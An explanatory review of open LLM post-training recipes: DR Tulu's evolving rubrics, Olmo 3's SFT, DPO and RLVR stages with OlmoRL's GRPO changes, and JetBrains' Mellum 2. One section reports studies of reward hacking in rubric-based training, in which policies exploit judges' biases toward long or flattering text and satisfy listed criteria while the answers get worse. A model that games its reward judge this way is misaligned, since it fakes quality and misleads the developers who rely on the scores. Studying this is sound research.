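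Step 4 selects criteria by how much their scores vary across answers, because GRPO learns from those differences. It doesn't account for importance, so it would keep a trivial criterion that half the answers meet over an essential one that nearly all of them meet. If the policy completely stops producing a bad behavior, step 4 also drops the criterion against it, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the behavior again if it returns.

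The training used GRPO in Ai2's Open Instruct code, with rollouts one update old and DAPO's equal weighting of tokens. It started from a Qwen3-8B model that had been finetuned mostly on examples from GPT-5. The final reinforcement learning run took 27,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the last stage of Tülu 3 405B.

### How much the rubrics contributed

DR Tulu averaged 65.6 on four deep research benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research and 50.0 for the best earlier open model, Tongyi DeepResearch. The comparison with Tongyi DeepResearch is partly unfair because one benchmark scores citations, which the earlier open models didn't produce. All four benchmarks also use rubrics, so they reward the kind of answer DR Tulu was trained to write.

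Shao and colleagues tested the types of rubric by training an early finetuned checkpoint for 500 steps without adding new criteria.

| Training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning only | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Rubrics written without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
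| Rubrics written after searching | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The general rubric and finetuning alone had practically equal average scores, although the paper concludes that the general rubric did worse. These runs trained only on scientific questions, and every rubric improved the score on SQAv2, a test of answers about scientific literature. The general rubric lowered the other three scores, while the search-based rubrics mostly avoided this. In these short runs, better rubrics helped mainly by preventing losses on other tasks.

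Adding criteria during training raised the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over 2,500 steps, and the advantage grew over time. Random rewards did worse than either version, which matters because the starting model came from the Qwen family.

Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the run with the GPT models. The paper lists an average of 53.9 for the finetuned checkpoint, but the four scores in its table average 54.5. Measured from 54.5, the gain with Qwen was about 3.9 points, and most of it again came from SQAv2. The result suggests that the rubric stage doesn't depend on a stronger judge, although the earlier finetuning used answers from GPT-5.

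### Problems of learned reward models return

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's single number, but a language model judge still produces the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving the answer or by exploiting a bias, such as a preference for long or flattering text. The researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

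The second weakness is the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science rubrics. With a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 percent, according to *Checking the Checkers*. With a strong judge there was no such trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained model's answers met the listed criteria but were worse in ways the rubric didn't cover, much like the flower shop answer.

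Rewards that favor longer answers can also do great damage. In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained models on customer-style dialogue with a noisy learned reward. With both PPO and GRPO, answers grew much longer and performance collapsed. They argue that a better value model can filter out some of the noise, and their own method avoided the collapse. If this holds elsewhere, dropping the value model may be riskier with judged rewards than with an answer key.

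The remedies resemble those used in RLHF. DeepSeekMath had retrained its reward model on the policy's latest answers to keep up with the policy as it changed, and DR Tulu rewrites its criteria for the same reason. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to specialize in a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

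DR Tulu's experiments don't show how well changing the rubrics protects against a biased judge. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always score best on the benchmarks, and suspect that some models had adapted to the training judge's preferences. New criteria can penalize a recurring flaw once GPT-4.1 detects it, but the same GPT-4.1-mini still scores every answer. A more direct test would be to have people compare answers from different points in training without a rubric.

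## Olmo 3: verified and judged rewards in one recipe

Ai2 used both checking programs and a language model judge to train Olmo 3, a family of fully open models released on November 20, 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretrained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and three kinds of model built on them: Think, which reasons at length; Instruct, which answers more directly; and RL-Zero.

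Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model that succeeds Tülu 3, is trained in the same three stages: SFT, DPO and RLVR. In a conversation on Interconnects in summer 2026, Lambert said the team had added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of reproducing DeepSeek-R1's. He considers adding reasoning to an existing recipe easier, but thinks DeepSeek's recipe leaves more room for improvement.

### Learning to reason by imitation

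The SFT data for Think 7B has 2.27 million examples, more than twice as many as Tülu 3's. Most of the reasoning comes from two open models. QwQ-32B wrote solutions for math, code and prompts with constraints, and DeepSeek-R1 answered chat and safety prompts. A third of the examples are math problems from OpenThoughts3, an existing collection that includes each problem 16 times with different solutions.

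This stage already used verifiers. Ettinger and colleagues kept answers to constraint prompts only if they passed the checking functions, and QwQ-32B's answers to a large set of Python problems only if they passed tests written by GPT-4.1. STaR had filtered answers in the same way, but its answers came from the model being trained.

### Preference pairs without a judge

Tülu 3's method of having GPT-4o grade answers from many models was harder to repeat for Think, because few models openly show their reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues instead took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge compare the two. The dataset covers 200,000 prompts.

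This approach, delta learning, assumes that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. An experiment on an early 7B checkpoint, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, supports this. Further supervised finetuning on Qwen3 32B's answers alone lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the small model's, instead raised the checkpoint's average to 72.9. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2, so imitating a much stronger model made the checkpoint worse. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the checkpoint's SFT data already contained better examples. However, DPO lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points.

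Contrast between the chosen and rejected answers also mattered for Instruct, where the team still used a GPT judge for some pairs. Switching the judge to GPT-4.1 and using newer models for the answers gave an average of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from OLMo 2's old preference data. The newer models' answers were probably all too good to differ much within a pair. Including answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4, and adding pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

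Both kinds of pair favored longer answers, so for Instruct's chat prompts the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered math scores after DPO, but the model, which gave shorter answers, performed better after reinforcement learning.

### Why DPO still comes before reinforcement learning

By the time of Olmo 3, most leading recipes had dropped DPO. Ettinger and colleagues kept it after comparing four versions of the 7B model on ten benchmarks. The versions that included reinforcement learning were trained with it for 1,000 steps.

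| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

The full recipe did best, and DPO alone did better than RLVR alone. But RLVR added 1.8 points to the SFT checkpoint and only 1.4 to the DPO checkpoint, so these averages don't support the paper's claim that RLVR yields greater improvements after DPO. DPO provided a better starting point, and RLVR improved both checkpoints by similar amounts. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, and longer reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint might have closed the gap.

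DPO also takes little compute. The full learning rate sweep for the 32B model took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, while reinforcement learning for the first version took about five days on 224 GPUs.

The DPO checkpoint also had higher pass@k than the SFT checkpoint on AIME, up to 32 attempts per problem. That gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO expanded what the model can solve, but 32 attempts are few compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used to look for such a change.

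Lambert gives an explanation on Interconnects that is more specific to Ai2's situation. He thinks that finetuning on other models' answers leaves a model with small flaws, which DPO then corrects. A company that generates its SFT data with its own RL-trained models would gain less from DPO. Timbers adds that others may have dropped preference training partly because it went out of fashion, since Nvidia reported large gains from an RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super.

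### A different reward for each domain

Think's reinforcement learning data has 104,869 prompts in four domains.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 | A program compares the answer with the key, using algebra software | 0 or 1 |
| Code | 23,110 | A program runs the answer on test cases | 0 or 1, or the share of tests passed |
| Instructions with constraints | 30,186 | Checking functions test each constraint | 1 if the answer meets all of them, otherwise 0 |
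| Chat | 21,387 | A language model judges the answer | Any value from 0 to 1 |

A program therefore decides the reward for about 80 percent of the prompts. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning turned off, judges the responses to the rest. Some chat prompts come with a reference answer, which the judge compares with the policy's answer. For open-ended requests, it rates the quality of the response without a reference. The judge gives one overall score, whereas DR Tulu uses a separate rubric for each question.

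The programs depend on language models too. For several of the code datasets, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write a solution and test cases for each problem. They kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests, and then deleted the tests it had failed. The solution therefore passes every remaining test, even where it is wrong.

The constraint prompts came from Pyatkin and colleagues' work on IFBench, but the reward is stricter. An answer that meets four of five constraints now gets no reward instead of partial credit.

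When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B model only on constraint prompts, IFEval rose but AlpacaEval 2 fell, which is the familiar tradeoff between following constraints and chat quality. When they trained on all four domains, IFEval rose about as much and AlpacaEval 2 stayed high. They credit the judge's rewards. But the judge scores only chat prompts, so an empty answer to a constraint prompt still earns a full reward if it meets the constraints. The judge's rewards protect the quality of these answers indirectly, because good chat answers keep earning rewards and the same weights produce answers to both kinds of prompt.

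Each domain's training reward was lower in the mixed run than in a run on that domain alone, but benchmark scores were similar or better. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing reduces overoptimization. A simpler explanation for some of the difference in reward may be that a mixed run trains much less on each domain in the same number of steps.

### What each stage added

| Benchmark | 32B: SFT | DPO | RLVR (3.0) | Longer RLVR (3.1) | 7B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
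|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| OMEGA (math) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
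| PopQA (little-known facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Across the paper's 17 benchmarks, the 32B model averages 69.7 after SFT, 71.7 after DPO and 73.4 after the first version of RLVR. Almost three quarters of the net gain from RLVR comes from IFEval and IFBench. RLVR improves competition math and coding only slightly, and less than DPO did. The gain on OMEGA is larger, but half of the math training prompts come from OMEGA's training set.

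RLVR improved Instruct much more than Think. The 32B Instruct model's AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RLVR. Think had already learned most of its math reasoning from other models' solutions, so Instruct had more room to improve. Instruct could write up to 16,000 tokens in training, so it may have learned to do some of its reasoning in the visible answer.

### Olmo 3.1 and longer training

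Ai2 trained the first version of Think 32B for 750 steps of reinforcement learning. After releasing it, Ai2 continued the run to 2,300 steps and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, almost ten times as many as the last stage of Tülu 3 405B. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of compute, while performance was still improving.

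The average over the 17 benchmarks rose from 73.4 to 76.3. Most of the increase came from IFBench, which gained 20.5 points, and safety, which gained 14.8. The other 15 benchmarks gained about 1 point on average, although AIME and ZebraLogic improved by roughly 4 to 6. Longer training therefore helped most with following unfamiliar constraints, which Tülu 3 had hardly learned to do.

The safety gain is surprising because safety scores fell during RLVR in Tülu 3 and most of the OLMo 2 models, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also has no separate safety set. Some of its chat prompts come from Tülu 3's finetuning data, however, and may include harmful requests. The paper doesn't mention the safety gain in its discussion of the longer run, which describes benchmarks other than math, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged, apart from AlpacaEval 2.

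The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 and then 69.1, which erased the whole gain from DPO. The 7B model had not lost chat quality, but it trained for less time. Using a judge to score answers to a fifth of the prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that chat quality holds up over a long run. The judge and AlpacaEval 2 may also score different answers highly.

### OlmoRL's changes to GRPO

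OlmoRL is Ai2's name for the training method and software behind these runs. It starts from GRPO and adopts most of the changes that other groups had published earlier in 2025. For each question, it maximizes

(1/N) Σ min(π_old/π_vLLM, ρ) · min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the group's answers, N is their total number, and A is the answer's reward minus the group's average.

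Olmo 3 takes the equal weighting of tokens and the looser upper clipping limit from DAPO. Like Dr. GRPO, it computes the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. It also removes the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues report that this didn't cause overoptimization or instability, but Olmo 3.1's falling AlpacaEval 2 score makes the claim about overoptimization less convincing.

The new factor, π_old/π_vLLM, corrects for a mismatch between vLLM, which generates the answers, and the separate program that does the training. Even with identical weights, the two can assign a token slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently. If vLLM gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the training program gives it 0.33, the factor is 1.1, so each occurrence counts a little more to make up for vLLM sampling the token a little too rarely. The cap ρ keeps a few tokens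 with very large factors from dominating the update. Huang and colleagues had turned off dropout for a related reason.

When a recipe mixes rewards, removing the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose rewards vary more. Suppose four of eight math answers are right, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. For a chat prompt, the judge might give four answers 0.8 and the other four 0.7, for advantages of +0.05 and −0.05. Ordinary GRPO would rescale both sets to +1 and −1. OlmoRL doesn't rescale them, so each math answer counts ten times as much as each chat answer. This limits the damage when the judge's small distinctions are mostly noise, but it also gives chat less influence than its share of the prompts suggests.

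Before training the 7B model, the team sampled eight answers to each prompt and removed prompts that the model solved more than five times. During training, OlmoRL also discards groups whose answers all earn the same reward. DAPO made up for discarded groups by generating three times as many prompts as it needed. OlmoRL instead keeps requesting new answers until the batch is full, which Ettinger and colleagues call active sampling. In a test on math, active sampling kept batches full and made the training loss much steadier.

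### Keeping the GPUs busy with long answers

Think can generate up to 32,000 tokens per answer, 16 times Tülu 3's limit for MATH. In one representative run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, of which only 125 were spent updating the policy. The 32B run therefore used 160 GPUs for sampling and 64 for training, whereas Tülu 3 405B used most of its GPUs for training.

Answers also vary in length, so when a GPU generates a fixed batch, the short ones finish early and their places stay empty until the longest one is done. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens, so fixed batches would have wasted up to 54 percent of the sampling capacity. With continuous batching, a new answer starts as soon as another one ends.

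In-flight updates save even more time. Tülu 3's samplers finished their answers before loading new weights. OlmoRL replaces the weights while answers are still in progress, so the beginning of an answer may come from an older policy than the end. It also keeps the intermediate results that the old weights computed for the earlier tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report no loss of accuracy.

They measured each improvement in a two-hour test, using one machine for sampling and another for training.

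| Software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2's system | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
| With better coordination between processes | 1,358 |
| With in-flight updates | 2,949 |

Together, the changes made sampling 3.3 times as fast, and in-flight updates alone more than doubled the speed. Elsewhere, the paper claims a fourfold speedup. The original Think 7B run took about 15 days, and a repeat with the newer software reached similar performance in 6 days. In a separate comparison, the run time fell from 14 days on nine machines to 7 days on five, cutting machine time by a factor of 3.6.

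Much of this system comes from Tülu 3. It runs in Open Instruct, which Ai2 says the team first published in June 2023 with the original Tülu models. It still uses vLLM for sampling and DeepSpeed for training, and samples and trains at the same time, as Noukhovitch and colleagues had proposed. Noukhovitch is a core contributor to Olmo 3, and 16 of Tülu 3's 23 authors are on the new paper. Tülu 3's prompts reappear in all three stages. Olmo 3 no longer uses PPO, a value model, a reward model or a KL penalty, and SFT has moved to Ai2's pretraining software, where it runs eight times as fast.

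### RL-Zero as a test bed

Most open research on reinforcement learning from a base model uses Qwen, whose pretraining data is secret. Ai2 made the RL-Zero models so that researchers could run such experiments on a 7B model with known data. There are separate versions for math, code, constraints and chat, and one that mixes them.

The math version uses 13,300 problems. Ettinger and colleagues grouped similar questions from three large collections, kept one from each group, and then added DAPO's problems. They removed questions that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests, and questions the base model solved in all eight attempts. They also replaced the usual chat markers with plain instructions, because the base model had seen little special formatting and did much better without it. This change makes it less likely that later gains only reflect a badly chosen prompt.

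Accuracy on AIME rose quickly in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that, and pass@32 also improved. The starting and final scores were both close to DAPO's, which used a 32B Qwen model and about ten times as many steps. When the domains were mixed, scores improved in every domain, but less than in a run on that domain alone.

The team also checked for leaked test questions by training the base model with random rewards, and no benchmark improved. A large gain like Qwen's would have been a warning, but the lack of one could have other explanations. The word-for-word searches are a more direct check, although they can miss reworded questions. The general filter for Olmo 3's post-training data also removes a match only if at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences appear in the training example. This may be why Karouzos and colleagues, who counted any shared run of 13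 tokens, still found considerable overlap with some tests.

RL-Zero can also show what the earlier training contributed. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on two early base models. The one trained on too little reasoning data kept writing short answers and didn't learn to check its work or go back to fix mistakes.

### A similar recipe at JetBrains

By May 2026, the method had spread to the programming-tools company JetBrains, which released Mellum 2 that month. The model has 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by RLVR, with no DPO stage between them. Kojic and colleagues write that they chose RLVR over RLHF because a program can check the answers to every prompt in their data. They therefore didn't have to train a reward model, whose noise might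 have dominated the training signal. But their reward system also uses a language model to judge free-form answers, so they separate verified from judged rewards less strictly than that explanation suggests.

Mellum 2 trains on about 260,000 prompts covering code, math, tool use, constraints, puzzles and factual questions. The math problems it must solve without tools come from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Its algorithm also closely resembles OlmoRL, with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. To handle the mismatch between token probabilities in sampling and training, it ignores a token if the ratio of the two probabilities is below 0.5 or above 5.

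Reinforcement learning raised the thinking version's AIME score from 20.0 to 58.4 percent but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 75.1 to 69.9. The share of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 12.2 to 20.6 percent. Kojic and colleagues compare the similar increase in their Instruct model to the known effect of preference training on refusals, although their recipe contains no preference stage. The early Instruct runs also produced more thinking-aloud words, such as "wait" and "hmm". A penalty on such words cut them from 7.3 to 0.6 per math answer.

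### Olmo 3 against newer models

Kojic and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 Think 7B against newer open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose training data usually isn't.

| Benchmark (%) | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 14B | Mellum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 68.3 | 42.7 | 69.9 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 61.7 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 38.3 | 58.4 |
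| IFEval | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 59.7 | 76.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 71.3 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 29.3 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 48.7 | 15.9 | 6.6 | 70.0 | 20.6 |

Olmo 3 is still competitive in the skills that RLVR trained. On AIME, it trails Qwen3.5 4B by four problems out of 60. In knowledge, it is far behind even a model little more than half its size. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a similar gap to the older Qwen3 models mainly to Qwen's distillation from a much larger model.

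The comparison may be unfair to Olmo 3 in places. Kojic and colleagues had every model pick its most likely token at each step, while Ai2 tests with some randomness. The GPQA score is barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing and well below the 40.9 percent they measured for Olmo 3 Instruct, which suggests a problem with the test setup. JetBrains was also testing its own product.

### Fully open post-training in 2026

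JetBrains published Mellum 2's weights, including its SFT checkpoints, but announced no release of its training data. Other researchers can copy the method but can't trace what the model learned from which examples. Olmo 3 allows both, and JetBrains benefited. Kojic and colleagues reused the math problems, and because Ai2 had published its data for training on long documents, they could test that data as well. They found that it slightly lowered their scores.

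Of the other fully open models in Ai2's tests, K2-V2, a 70B model from the LLM360 project, came closest to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Olmo scored higher on AIME 2025 (78.1 to 70.3) but lower on GPQA (57.5 to 64.0). Ettinger and colleagues note that K2-V2 might score higher with longer answers than their tests allowed. Apertus, another fully open 70B model, solved almost no AIME problems.

The leading open-weight developers had meanwhile moved to more complicated recipes. Interconnects traces one of them, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, from Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026 to DeepSeek V4 in April and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. A developer first trains separate specialist models in areas such as math, coding and search, each with SFT and reinforcement learning. A general model then answers prompts across these areas, and training moves its probability for each token closer to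 that of the relevant specialist. The general model therefore gets feedback on every token instead of the single score per answer that a verifier gives.

Training specialists separately avoids the conflicts that arise when one run has to improve everything. Olmo 3's mixed RL-Zero run showed a mild form of this problem. Separate training also lets many teams work in parallel. Lambert says Olmo 3 had already stretched Ai2's organizational capacity, and that this is part of why its three-stage recipe is simple. Not every developer has switched. The 2026 models Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 use staged or repeated reinforcement learning without this kind of distillation.

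Nvidia released many of its datasets with Nemotron 3 Ultra, but Lambert would also like it to publish the specialists, so outsiders could study how to combine them. Nvidia found it hard to merge specialists into the general model when they had been trained on different SFT data from that model. At the time of the conversation, Ai2 had not yet scaled its recipe to many specialists, and Timbers was discussing with colleagues how to add the distillation step to its reinforcement learning code. Lambert had recently left Ai2, and Timbers was in his last days there.
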